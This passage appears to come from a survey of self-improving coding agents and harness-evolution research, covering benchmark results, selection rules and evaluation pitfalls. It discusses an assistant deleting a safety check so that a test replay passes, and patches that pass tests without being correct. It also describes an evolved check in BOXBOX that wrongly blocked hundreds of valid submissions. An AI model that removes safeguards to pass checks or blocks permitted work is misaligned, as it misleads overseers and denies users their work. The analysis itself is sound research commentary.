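The search for repairs has improved greatly. GenProg could rearrange existing statements, while a current agent can read a bug report, look for the cause and write a repair unlike any existing line of the program.

Its candidate patches probably also contain fewer crude deletions, because a model trained on human code tends to produce changes a programmer would make. Prophet benefited from a much simpler form of the same kind of knowledge. Such knowledge makes wrong patches less frequent but no easier to recognise, and a wrong patch that looks competent may be harder for a reviewer to spot than a missing block of code.

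The acceptance test has changed much less. SWE-bench counts a bug as solved when the patched program passes a set of tests. Qi and colleagues would call such a patch plausible, so a score such as Live-SWE-agent's is a rate of plausible patches. The rate of correct patches cannot be higher, and measuring it takes independent tests and a careful reading of each patch, as it did in 2015.

A similar problem to the libtiff case could arise in the calendar assistant. Suppose its harness blocks any entry with an unconfirmed date, and a user complains that it blocked a perfectly clear entry. Deleting the check makes the logged request succeed and leaves every ordinary request unchanged, so a replay of two hundred of them shows no errors. The entries that the check rightly stopped don't appear in the log as failures or as completed requests. The deletion therefore passes the gate unless the gate includes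 some of those entries and requires the assistant to keep blocking them.

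## Benchmark experiments with agents that rewrite their own code

GenProg searched for edits to other people's software, not its own. Since 2023, researchers have also applied this kind of search to the program that runs it, so that each round can produce a program that is better at making edits. They mostly keep the language model fixed, change only the code and text around it, and measure progress on benchmarks.

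### An improver applied to itself

The Self-Taught Optimizer, which Eric Zelikman, Eliana Lorch and colleagues developed in 2023, is an early example. It starts with an improver, a program that uses a language model to turn a solution to some task into a better one. To score the improver, the system runs it on several tasks and scores the solutions it produces. In simplified notation, for an improver $I$ and tasks with starting solutions $s_i$ and scoring functions $u_i$, the improver's own score is

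$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(I(s_i))$$

This score is the meta-utility. The improver is itself a program with a score, so the system can give it its own code as the next thing to improve:

$$I_{t+1} = I_t(I_t), \text{ with } \hat{u} \text{ as the score}$$

Suppose an improver program raises the scores of a date tool, a route planner and a sorting program by ten points on average. It then rewrites itself to generate five versions with the model instead of one, and the average gain grows to 14 points. The new improver makes the next edit. The model doesn't change, so all the progress comes from using it better.

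Zhang and colleagues, who developed the Darwin Gödel Machine, object that the tasks used to calculate the meta-utility don't always require the skills needed for self-improvement. For example, a program that is good at getting a model to write sorting code may be bad at rewriting improvers.

In 2025, Maxime Robeyns, Martin Szummer and Laurence Aitchison presented the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which edits its own entire codebase without a separate improver. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the system tests its agents on benchmarks and makes the best one the editor. One sub-agent then studies the archive of earlier versions and proposes an improvement, another writes the code, and a separate step verifies it. Because the best agent so far always does the editing, a version that scores poorly at first has little chance to produce better successors. Self-editing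 also risks breakdown. When Wang, Piękos and colleagues ran SICA for comparison in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026), it hit repeated errors after using 45% of its computing budget.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), from 2025, relies on benchmark scores where a Gödel machine would need proofs. It starts with a single coding agent, which has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and replacing files. For most of the work the agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so its scores are a record of that time. Every later agent descends from this first one, and the system keeps the working ones in an archive. A round goes as follows:

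1. The system selects a parent from the archive.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own benchmark runs and proposes a feature to add.
3. The parent receives the proposal as a task description, much like a bug report, and implements it in its own code. The result is a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on benchmark tasks.
5. If the new agent compiles and can still edit code, it enters the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

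Every agent in the archive has some chance of being selected as the next parent. That chance rises with the agent's score and falls with the number of working children it already has. A simplified version of the rule divides the score by one plus the number of children. An agent that solves 40% of tasks and has three children then gets a weight of 10, while an agent that solves 30% and has none gets a weight of 30, so it is three times as likely to be selected.

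The archive's entry requirement is much looser than the accept-or-keep rule, because a new agent can score worse than its parent and still get in. The line of descent that led to the best agent included two drops in score, so a rule that required an improvement every time would have ended it early. Nobody has to work with the weaker agents during an experiment, but an office assistant that explored in this way would need to keep its archive separate from the version in service, or users would get the failed experiments too.

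Tests are expensive, so the DGM runs them in stages. On SWE-bench Verified, each new agent first gets 10 tasks to check that it can edit code. Agents that pass get another 50 tasks. Only an agent that solves more than 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the two best in the archive gets 140 more, for a total of 200. Most agents therefore have only a rough score. With 60 tasks, a score near 40% has a standard deviation of about six percentage points, so the system often picks parents based on score differences that chance could explain.

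After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. The system selected this agent for its high score, so the score somewhat overstates its ability. But under the staging rules, an agent this good runs on 200 tasks, which gives its score a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. Luck could therefore explain only a small part of the 30-point rise.

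The other benchmark, Polyglot, consists of programming exercises in several languages and allows a more direct check of whether the gain extends beyond the tasks that guided the search. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on those 50 tasks and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, which includes tasks that played no part in the search. The gain was smaller on the full benchmark, at 16.5 points compared with 24, but the score still more than doubled.

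The changes were sensible and fairly ordinary. The first agent could only view and replace whole files, while later versions could view selected lines and replace single strings. Other versions made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best, or took earlier attempts into account when making new ones. Zhang and colleagues had deliberately kept the first agent simple, which left plenty of easy improvements to find. Making several attempts also uses more computing per task, and an unchanged agent given the same number of attempts might have achieved some of the same gain.

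Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with two reduced versions. In one, the first agent did all the editing and its improved descendants were only tested. Scores rose early and then levelled off. In the other, the system kept no archive and always edited the latest working version, so one bad edit made every later improvement harder. The full system scored higher than either version on both benchmarks.

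They also tested whether the improvements carried over to other models and tasks:

| Test | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, same model as in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Evolved on SWE-bench, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Evolved on Polyglot, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

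The gains with other models show that the DGM's improvements to its agent were not all specific to one model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved three times as many tasks with the evolved agent as with the first one, with which it had solved no more than its predecessor. The first agent's simple tools had probably limited its performance.

The agent evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the one evolved there, but the Polyglot agent gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench. This is probably because Polyglot tasks mostly involve writing one file, while SWE-bench tasks often require coordinated edits to several. Better file editing helps with both, but practising on single files does little to develop the other skills SWE-bench requires. This suggests that when software learns from logs, improvements learned from difficult requests carry over to easy ones better than the reverse. In a further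 test, an agent evolved only on Python exercises did about as well in other languages as one evolved on all of them.

A single DGM run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The DGM could edit only its agents' code. The model stayed frozen, and the system could not change how it selected parents or maintained the archive. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that it also could not change the step that turns evaluation logs into an instruction for the next edit. The agents could get better at making repairs, but the procedure for deciding what to repair stayed fixed.

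### Does better coding mean better self-modification?

The DGM selects parents largely by how well they solve programming tasks, which assumes that an agent that codes better is also better at improving itself. This is plausible because self-modification is a programming task. Comparison with the reduced version, in which the first agent did all the editing, also gives the assumption some support. Letting improved agents do the editing helped, which would be unexpected if they were no better at it than the first agent.

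The agent has to work out from its failures which feature is worth requesting, as well as write it. An agent that is good at repairing other people's code can still choose the wrong features for its own.

Wang and colleagues compared the coding scores that guide SICA and the DGM with how well an agent's descendants later performed. On the two benchmarks, the correlations were between 0.27 and 0.44, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Agents with higher coding scores tended to have better descendants, but a search guided by those scores will often select the wrong agent to build on.

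Their own system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, judges a parent by its whole family. Biologists call an ancestor together with all its descendants a clade. For an agent $a$, the system adds up the tasks that the members of its clade passed and failed, and calculates

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a) = \frac{n^C_{\text{success}}(a)}{n^C_{\text{success}}(a) + n^C_{\text{failure}}(a)}$$

The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agent to modify next by estimating clade-metaproductivity (CMP) from the combined results of each agent and its descendants. Suppose every agent is tested on 60 tasks. Agent A solves 30 and its two children solve 20 and 19, while agent B solves 24 and its children solve 33 and 36. A has the higher individual score, 50% to 40%, but B's family has the higher combined score, 52% (93 of 180) to 38% (69 of 180). The Huxley-Gödel Machine is therefore more likely to choose B as the next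 parent. It also decides after every task whether to test an existing agent further or create a new one, so an agent that fails nine tasks in a row doesn't keep using up tests.

The family measure had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with later success. Some of this advantage is expected, because the measure already includes descendants' results. It can't help with a new agent, which has no family yet.

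Wang and colleagues prove that a system with access to the true value of CMP could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that tests are repeatable, that only the final agent's score matters and that searching for proofs uses no resources. The real system only estimates CMP, so the theorem gives a reason to estimate it but doesn't guarantee that the system will make the same decisions as a Gödel machine.

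On SWE-bench Verified, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent scored 56.67%, while the best agents from SICA and the DGM scored 50% and 53.33%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used less than half the computing time of the slower of the other two systems. The percentages fit 34, 30 and 32 solved tasks out of 60. If the test had 60 tasks, the lead was only two to four tasks, which could easily be luck. Better evidence comes from a test in which the researchers took an agent evolved with GPT-5 mini and ran it with the stronger GPT-5 on another set of bug reports, SWE-bench Lite. It matched the best human-designed agents whose results the benchmark's maintainers had checked.

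### Making the improvement procedure editable

*Hyperagents*, by two of the DGM's developers and other researchers, tests the same assumption on tasks other than programming. An agent that learns to review papers gets no better at editing code, so a system that relies on progress at its task to improve its code editing should stall. A hyperagent is a single editable program that combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which edits both the task agent and itself. The meta agent can read all earlier agents and their results, and no fixed step determines what it changes.

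Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times on two tasks, predicting whether a conference accepted a paper and writing reward functions that train a simulated four-legged robot. On test papers, hyperagents had a median accuracy of 71%. The original DGM scored 0%, and a version that the researchers had adapted to the task by hand scored 59%.

Measuring the improvement from 0% exaggerates the progress, because the first agent scored zero for putting its answers in the wrong format, and part of the gain came from learning to format them correctly. A reviewing agent that other researchers had designed by hand scored 63%, so the real advantage was about eight points. The difference between the hyperagents and the hand-adapted DGM was not statistically significant. This suggests that the editable procedure did at least as well as one that people had to redesign for each task.

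A transfer experiment isolates the improvement procedure better. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents from the paper and robot tasks and had them build agents for a new task, grading solutions to mathematics problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. They froze the meta agent so that it could not improve itself during the test. They measured gains as increases in the share of grades that matched those of human experts.

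| Carried over from the earlier tasks | Median gain after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points |
| Task agent only | 10 points |
| Meta agent only | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

Almost all of the benefit came from the meta agent, so the system had learned something general about how to improve agents. Again, the starting score of zero reflects a formatting failure. When the hyperagents could keep changing themselves for 200 rounds, those with the earlier experience reached 64% and those without it reached 61%, a difference that could be due to chance. The experience seems to speed up early progress without clearly raising the final score.

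Much of what the meta agents learned concerned keeping records. They wrote code that stored every generation's scores and checked whether recent generations were doing better than older ones. They also kept notes on causes. In one note, an agent wrote that generation 66 had accepted 94% of papers because the previous generation had overcorrected. The next edit added explicit grounds for rejection.

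In the main experiments, a hyperagent could rewrite how it looked for improvements, but the rules for selecting parents and evaluating agents stayed fixed, partly for safety.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, September 2026), the newest result of this kind, uses two agents to improve optimisation algorithms, which search for the best solution to a mathematical problem. One agent edits the algorithm, and the other edits the prompt files that direct both agents. The paper reports that after 100 rounds the evolved algorithms beat the best human-designed ones on three kinds of problem. But the search appears to have scored its candidates on the same test problems used for the final results, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

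### Shared experience and tools built during a task

In the DGM, two lines of agents may each develop half of a good solution and never combine them. In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) select two parents at a time and give each the records of both. These records include each parent's earlier code changes, its attempt at a task it failed, and the log and result of that attempt. Each parent then produces one new agent. Selection favours agents that score well and, to a lesser degree, those that solve different tasks from their nearest rivals.

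Weng and colleagues compared the group method with their own version of the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), with each method creating the same number of agents. The group method's best agent solved 71.0% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, and the DGM's best solved 56.7%. Of the nine useful tool changes the researchers identified, the group method's best agent combined eight and the DGM's combined five. The other four were also in the DGM's archive, but on different branches.

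The rise from 20.0% to 71.0% isn't all due to evolution, because both methods switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last third of the run. The switch doesn't make the comparison between them unfair, but their scores of 71.0% and 56.7% may come from different sets of tasks. The full benchmark has 500 tasks, so any score on it is a multiple of 0.2%. A score of 56.7% isn't, but it matches 34 tasks out of 60. No whole number of tasks out of 60 gives 71.0%, which matches 355 out of 500.

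A second experiment avoids that problem. Weng and colleagues planted a bug in an agent's own code and counted the rounds it needed to repair it. The damaged agent took 1.4 rounds on average over five trials when it had access to a healthy agent's records, compared with five rounds when it worked alone. A deployed loop could apply this by keeping a healthy older version's logs and code available during repairs, as well as its installation file. Weng and colleagues estimate that a full run of either method on SWE-bench costs about $13,000.

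Live-SWE-agent, from 2025, builds its tools while working on a bug, so it doesn't need generations or an archive. Zhou and colleagues report a gain of about five points, much smaller than the DGM's, but the starting agent already solved most tasks and so had much less room to improve. The agent can fit its tools to the repository, but it has to spend time building them for every bug.

*Mendel Gödel Machine*, by Changzhi Liu and colleagues (August 2026), proposes "comparative evolution" for coding agents that rewrite their own code.

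### How much the raw logs add

These systems differ in how much of the past record the editing agent can read. A DGM parent gets the logs of its own tests, a pair of group-evolving agents share theirs, and a hyperagent can read the whole archive. None of the comparisons so far isolates the effect of the logs, because the methods also differ in other ways.

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, tested it directly. Their system, released in March 2026, uses one coding agent as a proposer to write harnesses for another model. The proposer doesn't rewrite itself, so Meta-Harness is a simpler system than the DGM. Each round has three steps:

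1. The proposer searches a folder that contains the code, scores and complete traces of every earlier candidate, and then writes new harnesses.
2. The system checks that each new harness runs and scores it on a set of search tasks.
3. It saves the new code, scores and traces in the folder for the next round.

The proposer, Claude Code with the model Opus 4.6, chooses which earlier version to build on and which files to read. In the most demanding experiment, it read a median of 82 files per round. One evaluation in that experiment could produce ten million tokens (word fragments), far more than the model can take in at once, so the proposer used ordinary search commands to look through the files.

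To find out what the traces contribute, Lee and colleagues ran the search with three levels of access. The task was to build a harness that helps a model classify texts. The model received labelled examples one at a time, stored selected information from them, and then predicted criminal charges from case descriptions, diseases from symptoms, or the ingredients of a chemical reaction from its product. The table gives the accuracy of the candidates.

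| What the proposer could read | Median candidate | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Code, scores and summaries written by a model | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Code, scores and full traces | 50.0% | 56.7% |

The traces raised the median by about 15 points. The summaries barely changed the median, and the best candidate was slightly worse with them than without. Even an average candidate from the search with full traces beat the best candidate from either of the other searches. Lee and colleagues conclude that summaries leave out details needed for diagnosis. For example, a summary might mention that the model confuses two similar charges, while the trace would show that the harness never gave it an example of one of them.

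This is the most relevant benchmark result for a system that repairs itself from logs. It supports storing complete traces and letting the diagnosing agent search them. Keeping only error counts, or having a model condense each day's runs into a paragraph, may discard most of the information that makes the logs useful.

The 15-point gain may not apply to other tasks, because the accuracies come from the search tasks, whose traces the proposer could read. Full traces help the proposer fit a harness to those particular tasks as well as fix real faults. The harness that Lee and colleagues finally selected scored 48.6% on separate test tasks, below the 56.7% that the best candidate reached during the search. It still beat ACE, the strongest human-designed harness in the comparison, by 7.7 points on the test tasks and by 2.9 points on nine datasets that had played no part in the search. The method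 therefore does find improvements that carry over to new tasks, but Lee and colleagues did not test the versions without traces on fresh tasks in the same way, so it is unknown how much of the lasting gain comes from the traces.

The benefit also varied with the task. The selected harness scored 16 points higher than ACE on criminal charges and nine higher on diseases, but two lower on chemistry, where better use of memory can't supply knowledge that the model doesn't have.

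On TerminalBench-2, Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks to search for a harness and to score it. The resulting harness solved 76.4% with Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for one of the two harnesses the search had started from. The difference is only one or two tasks, and they had no held-out tasks to confirm it. This small gain is consistent with the weak results Park and colleagues got when they ran Meta-Harness against AutoSaddler.

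The record of that search shows how a proposer can use a long history. Its first two candidates each combined a repair to the harness's structure with a rewritten prompt, and both lowered the score. After reading the earlier code and results, the proposer identified the prompt, which both candidates shared, as the likely cause and tested the structural repairs without it. The two scores alone would not have shown whether the repairs or the prompt caused the drop. After more setbacks, the proposer tried adding to the harness without changing the parts that worked, and this produced the best candidate.

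Full logs help only an agent that can search them. When Ge and colleagues gave GPT-4o the whole log of a failed run to read at once, it did no better than chance at naming the action that caused the failure. Lee and colleagues used a much newer model as their proposer, and it could choose what to read and test its guesses in the next round. They believe this approach became practical only with the coding agents of early 2026.

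## Controlled comparisons: where the measured gains come from

When a self-rewriting agent scores higher than its first version, its new code may simply be better. But the search may also have given the agent more attempts at each task, or picked a version that had been lucky. The new code may contain rules that help only with the test tasks. Or it may have fixed something trivial, such as the wrongly formatted answers that gave the first paper-reviewing agents in the hyperagent experiments a score of zero. Each explanation needs its own test:

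| Explanation | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| Extra attempts | Give the unchanged agent as many attempts and the same feedback |
| Luck in selection | Run the chosen version again, and repeat the whole search |
| Familiarity with the tasks | Use tasks that played no part in the search |
| Repair of a trivial defect | Start from a well-built harness, and don't mark answers down for their format |

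A gain that survives all four is probably a lasting improvement. Most studies make only some of these comparisons.

### Giving every method the same number of attempts

A search that tries five harnesses on a task also makes five attempts at the task. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, point out that earlier studies never gave the unchanged agent as many attempts. Their comparison allowed each method five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, and every method started from a harness that gave the model only a command line.

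The agent had to judge its own work in one version of the experiment, and was told whether each attempt had passed the benchmark's tests in the other. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the three models. The last column counts a task as solved if any of the five attempts passed.

| Method | What it does with five attempts | Without test results | With test results |
|---|---|---|---|
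| Unchanged harness | Makes only one | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Parallel sampling | Makes them independently and picks one | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | Bases each attempt on a summary of the last | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | Rewrites one shared harness after each round | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | Rewrites the harness separately for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Without test results, harness evolution did slightly worse than leaving the harness alone, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. An agent that misjudges its own work will write those misjudgments into the harness. With test results, all the methods did much better, but the simple ones still led on average. Evolution trailed parallel sampling mostly because of its results with GPT-5.4 mini. With GPT-5.4, evolution was slightly ahead, 89.3% to 87.1%.

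Wang and colleagues also compare parallel sampling's 82.0% with the 69.7% that the evolved harness achieves in a single attempt. This comparison is less fair, because parallel sampling used the tests to choose one of five answers. An office assistant has no such tests for a new request. An evolved harness could still be useful there if it improved the first attempt, so the result on new tasks matters more.

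For that test, they evolved the harness on 45 tasks, chose the best version on 10 others and ran it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. Wang and colleagues interpret this as severe overfitting. But when they evolved and tested the harness on the same tasks, the single-attempt gain was only about two points, so there was little improvement to lose on new tasks. The search was brief, at five rounds, and found little of use. The test could also have missed a small gain, because each of the 34 tasks is worth about three points in a single run.

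The result was different for long games whose rules the agent has to discover by playing. Wang and colleagues compared a fixed harness with one that the agent could revise during the game, using the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3 and allowing 2,000 actions with each harness. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with the fixed harness, 59.3 when it could keep notes, and 77.5 when it could also write tools and skills. GPT-5.6 Terra went from 21.1 to 38.2. The tools included one that compared successive frames and one that recorded which states led to which.

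These gains can't come from extra attempts, since the budget was the same. The starting harness was also already strong. But each revision served a single game, and the experiment didn't test whether a tool from one game helps in another. On five longer simulations, such as running a theme park, the advantage was smaller. The system scored 54.7, compared with 48.3 for Opus 4.8.

### More reliable, or able to do more?

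Extra attempts can also show what kind of improvement a new harness has made. Suppose the calendar assistant handles four test requests ten times each. The old version gets each request right in two of its ten attempts. The new version gets two of the requests right every time and never gets the other two right.

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in *k* attempts. If the agent made *n* attempts at each of *N* tasks and succeeded $c_i$ times on task *i*, the estimate is

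$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \prod_{j=0}^{k-1} \frac{n - c_i - j}{n - j}$$

The product is the chance that *k* attempts, drawn at random from the *n* recorded ones, are all failures. For two attempts by the old assistant, it is 8/10 × 7/9, or about 62%, so pass@2 is about 38%.

| Attempts allowed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 20% | 38% | 53% | 78% | 100% |
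| New version | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A user who asks only once should prefer the new version, but one who can ask ten times and recognise a right answer should prefer the old version, because it can handle all four requests. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) use "elicitation" for more frequent success on tasks the agent could already solve, and "expansion" for success on tasks it had never solved.

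They used Meta-Harness to optimise a harness for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, on the three kinds of text classification that Lee and colleagues had used. They then compared GPT-OSS-20B on the optimised harness with the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on the original harness. Each cell shows pass@1 and pass@64 on separate test cases.

| What the model predicts | Small model, old harness | Small model, optimised | Large model, old harness |
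|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, from symptoms | 82.1 / 95.8 | 84.7 / 94.8 | 85.1 / 95.8 |
| Criminal charges (LawBench) | 18.9 / 53.0 | 44.0 / 56.0 | 28.0 / 60.0 |
| Chemical ingredients | 6.3 / 28.0 | 9.6 / 32.0 | 16.9 / 35.0 |

On LawBench, the optimised small model led the large one by 16.05 points with one attempt, but the large model overtook it at eleven attempts and led by four points at 64. The old harness had solved 53 of the 100 cases at least once. The optimised harness solved 49 of those and seven new ones. Those 49 cases account for 21 of the 25 points gained at pass@1, so the improvement came mostly from getting the model to solve more reliably the cases it could already solve.

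Even the seven new cases may not all reflect new abilities. If the agent has a 1% chance of solving a case, it will fail all 64 attempts about half the time ($0.99^{64} \approx 0.53$), so some cases will be counted as solved or unsolved by luck. When Kim and colleagues prepared the harness's memory once, instead of rebuilding it for each attempt, the number of solved cases was 53 again, while the single-attempt score stayed near 44%.

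Elicitation is still valuable because most users ask once, and a rise from 19% to 44% would make a large difference to them. Expansion matters more to a loop that learns from its own successful runs, since a task it never solves produces no successful run to learn from.

#### A search that reached new evidence

A harness can help an agent solve more problems by changing what the agent sees. HotpotQA questions require information from more than one document. One was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The old harness searched once, then restated the question as its second query. In 128 attempts, it never retrieved the article on the producer, George Litto, and the agent reported that the producer was not mentioned.

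The optimised harness used its second query to look up the name it had just found. It retrieved the article in 125 of 128 attempts and answered correctly in 122. Given more attempts, the old harness would have kept sending the same useless query. The calendar assistant could gain in the same way if a new tool let it read attachments that the old version ignored.

This was only one question, and the gains on hard questions were limited. With 128 attempts, the small model (Qwen3-8B) solved 70.7% of the hard questions on the old harness and at most 73.2% on the optimised ones, while the larger Qwen3-32B solved 78.1% on the old harness. These percentages match 29, 30 and 32 questions out of 41, so the differences are one to three questions. When Kim and colleagues repeated the search with more emphasis on hard questions, the agent answered them correctly in more of its attempts but still solved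 73.2% of them.

AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone and web applications, gives better evidence of expansion. The optimised harnesses raised coverage of hard tasks from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%. The best one matched the performance of the old harness with the model set to reason for longer.

#### Defects in the scoring, and a rule that didn't transfer

Kim and colleagues also found that strict scoring could create false gains. The original HotpotQA scorer rejected "Marcy Playground was formed first" because the reference answer was just "Marcy Playground". Under that rule, the larger model scored below the smaller one, and a harness could have gained points by shortening answers. Kim and colleagues switched to a scorer that accepts such sentences. The main pattern remained when they also used the new scorer during the search, so answer format alone doesn't explain the results.

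Their study comes closest to making all four comparisons, since they also repeated each optimisation three times. The average gain over the old harness shrank in every group of runs as the number of attempts grew.

When the text-classification harness was moved to three new datasets, it scored 6 to 11 points lower than the original harness on each at 64 attempts. The code explains one of the failures. The harness chose its prompt by the number and length of the possible labels, and one prompt allowed several labels in an answer. That suits criminal cases with several charges, but Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions, accepts only one label. Asked about a customer who needed a card and lived in the United States, the agent gave two labels, one of them right, and got no credit. A bank's support system could have the same fault if it reused a skill from a legal office.

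### When the frozen harness wins

An evolved harness can also do worse than the one it replaces. In *BOXBOX*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents spend four hours making real programs run faster. The score was the speed-up of the fastest program version that still worked correctly. They evolved a harness on 40 projects, chose a harness version on 10 and tested it on 50 others, three times each. The evolved harness produced an average speed-up of 1.281 times, compared with 1.442 times for the frozen harness.

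One cause was a check that the search added in the fifth round, after agents had submitted code without good evidence of a speed-up. The check required a file with at least three timings for the old and new code, proof that the output was correct, and a gain larger than the noise. This was a reasonable response to the failures in the log.

But the check only worked if the code was in a particular folder. On one test project, the agent had prepared its evidence in a different folder, so the check couldn't find the new version and rejected the submission with an instruction to repair the evidence. The agent kept making repairs, and the check blocked 473 submissions over three hours and 46 minutes, nearly the whole run. Tan and colleagues analysed this run as an example and don't say how many others the check spoiled. Their average gives extra weight to projects with little speed-up, so a few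 blocked runs could lower it noticeably.

The selection procedure also made a bad result more likely. It compared only three evolved versions on the validation projects and left out the starting harness, so the starting harness could not be selected, as it could have been under the accept-or-keep rule. Training runs lasted 45 minutes and test runs four hours, so problems that emerge late in a run were unlikely to appear during the search.

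Tan and colleagues instead propose BoxBox, a system in which the agent can pause its work, review its own log and rewrite its harness before continuing. A separate program, called the kernel, checks the new code, loads it without losing the session, and restores the old code if loading fails. Agents usually paused for a review five times per run, and the reviews took a median of 2% of the time. The speed-up rose to 1.702 times, compared with 1.539 times for an outside controller that revised the harness between attempts.

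In one run, an agent appeared to have made a compiler 9.4% faster. When it alternated runs of the old and new code, the difference almost disappeared. The agent then built this comparison into a tool and used it to reject several later changes that didn't help. The tool improved the rest of that run, but Tan and colleagues didn't test whether it would help with another project.

Part of BoxBox's advantage may come from pausing for review rather than from the new code. In one review, the agent's instruction to itself was to stop working on logging and investigate the database. A frozen harness with regular reviews could also have produced that advice, because it concerns the current task. On a sample of 14 projects, the speed-up was 1.584 for the full system and 1.508 when reviews took place every 30 minutes instead of at the agent's request. It was 1.349 when the agent chose when to review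 but could edit only certain parts of the harness. Freedom to edit more of the harness therefore seems to matter, though the sample is small.

### Gains that carried over to new tasks

*HarnessBank* (Luo, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest positive results. Its system keeps a collection of harnesses sorted by which part each one changes and which failure it addresses. Claude Opus 4.8 writes the changes, and a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, does the tasks. A candidate must run in a working test environment, trigger its new code at least once, and show a statistically significant improvement over its parent. The version that does best on the training tasks then runs on test tasks that the search never used.

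| Benchmark | One attempt, before and after | Within three attempts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 36.1 → 45.4 | 52.8 → 58.3 |
| LiveCode (programming) | 58.1 → 71.8 | 66.7 → 79.5 |
| Omni-MATH | 54.3 → 66.0 | 65.0 → 75.0 |
| BrowseComp+ (web research) | 16.9 → 30.8 | 33.8 → 49.2 |
| GDPval (office work) | 43.7 → 52.9 | 58.6 → 67.2 |
| AppWorld | 41.3 → 56.7 | 67.3 → 75.6 |
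| SWE-bench | 47.4 → 52.6 | 61.5 → 69.2 |

The first six gains are statistically significant. The SWE-bench test had only 26 tasks, so Luo and colleagues call that result preliminary. Each chosen harness was compared once on new tasks, so familiarity with the test tasks can't explain the six gains, and luck in selection is unlikely to.

Most of the improvement came from repairing a single defect. The model often used up its whole reasoning allowance and returned an empty answer. The evolved harness detected this and switched off extended reasoning for the next try. On five benchmarks, one type of failure accounted for 49% to 88% of all failures, so a single good repair could raise scores substantially. Two simpler repairs, a sixteen-times larger allowance and switching off extended reasoning altogether, didn't achieve the same gain on LiveCode. However, some of the gain may come from the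 extra try itself, which the harness gives the model within what counts as one attempt. Testing a frozen harness that only repeated empty runs would show how much.

Luo and colleagues conclude from the three-attempt scores that the harness expands the set of solvable tasks. Three attempts are too few to establish this, because a lead can shrink when both harnesses get more attempts. On LawBench, the optimised harness led the old one by 15 points at four attempts but by only three points at 64.

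The HarnessBank paper also compares its system with GEPA, which edits only prompts, and the Darwin Gödel Machine. HarnessBank made significant gains on four of five test sets, the Darwin Gödel Machine on one and GEPA on none. In one case, the Darwin Gödel Machine chose a version that had solved 73% of 15 tasks but solved only 53% when tested again, a drop caused by picking the best of many noisy scores. However, the rivals seem to have been at a disadvantage, because the 27-billion-parameter model wrote their changes, while HarnessBank's main experiments used Claude Opus 4.8.

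Which repairs helped also depended on the model. On AppWorld, a self-check that helped the 27-billion-parameter model added only 0.2 points for a larger model from the same family. On the mathematics problems, the smaller model reasoned for too long and Gemini 3 Flash not long enough, so they needed opposite corrections. An office that changes its assistant's model should therefore retest old repairs.

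AutoSaddler's gains transfer somewhat better. Park and colleagues' second GAIA2 run was weaker than their first but still beat the original harness by 5.6 points. When they trained AutoSaddler on data from a different simulated user, the gain was 5.9 points. The harness they evolved with Claude Opus 4.6 also raised the smaller Haiku 4.5's score by 5.6 points. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, although the second run suggests that the first overstated it.

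The SWE-Bench Pro experiment used different software projects for training and testing. Training on qutebrowser raised the score on Ansible from 40.6% to 58.0%, but the gains were only 5.5 points on Flipt and 2.4 on Element-web. Qutebrowser and Ansible are written mainly in Python, while Flipt and Element-web are not, so some of what the harness learned may apply more to Python projects than to software in general.

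In RRSI, Xia and colleagues went further and tested their harnesses on entirely different benchmarks. With Claude Opus 4.8, a harness evolved on Terminal-Bench 2.1 gained 6.0 points on the tasks that guided the search and 1.8 on SWE-bench Verified. A harness evolved on legal work gained 2.3 points on new legal tasks and 3.5 to 4.7 on three other office-work benchmarks. One evolved on engineering design gained 4.3 points on a second engineering benchmark.

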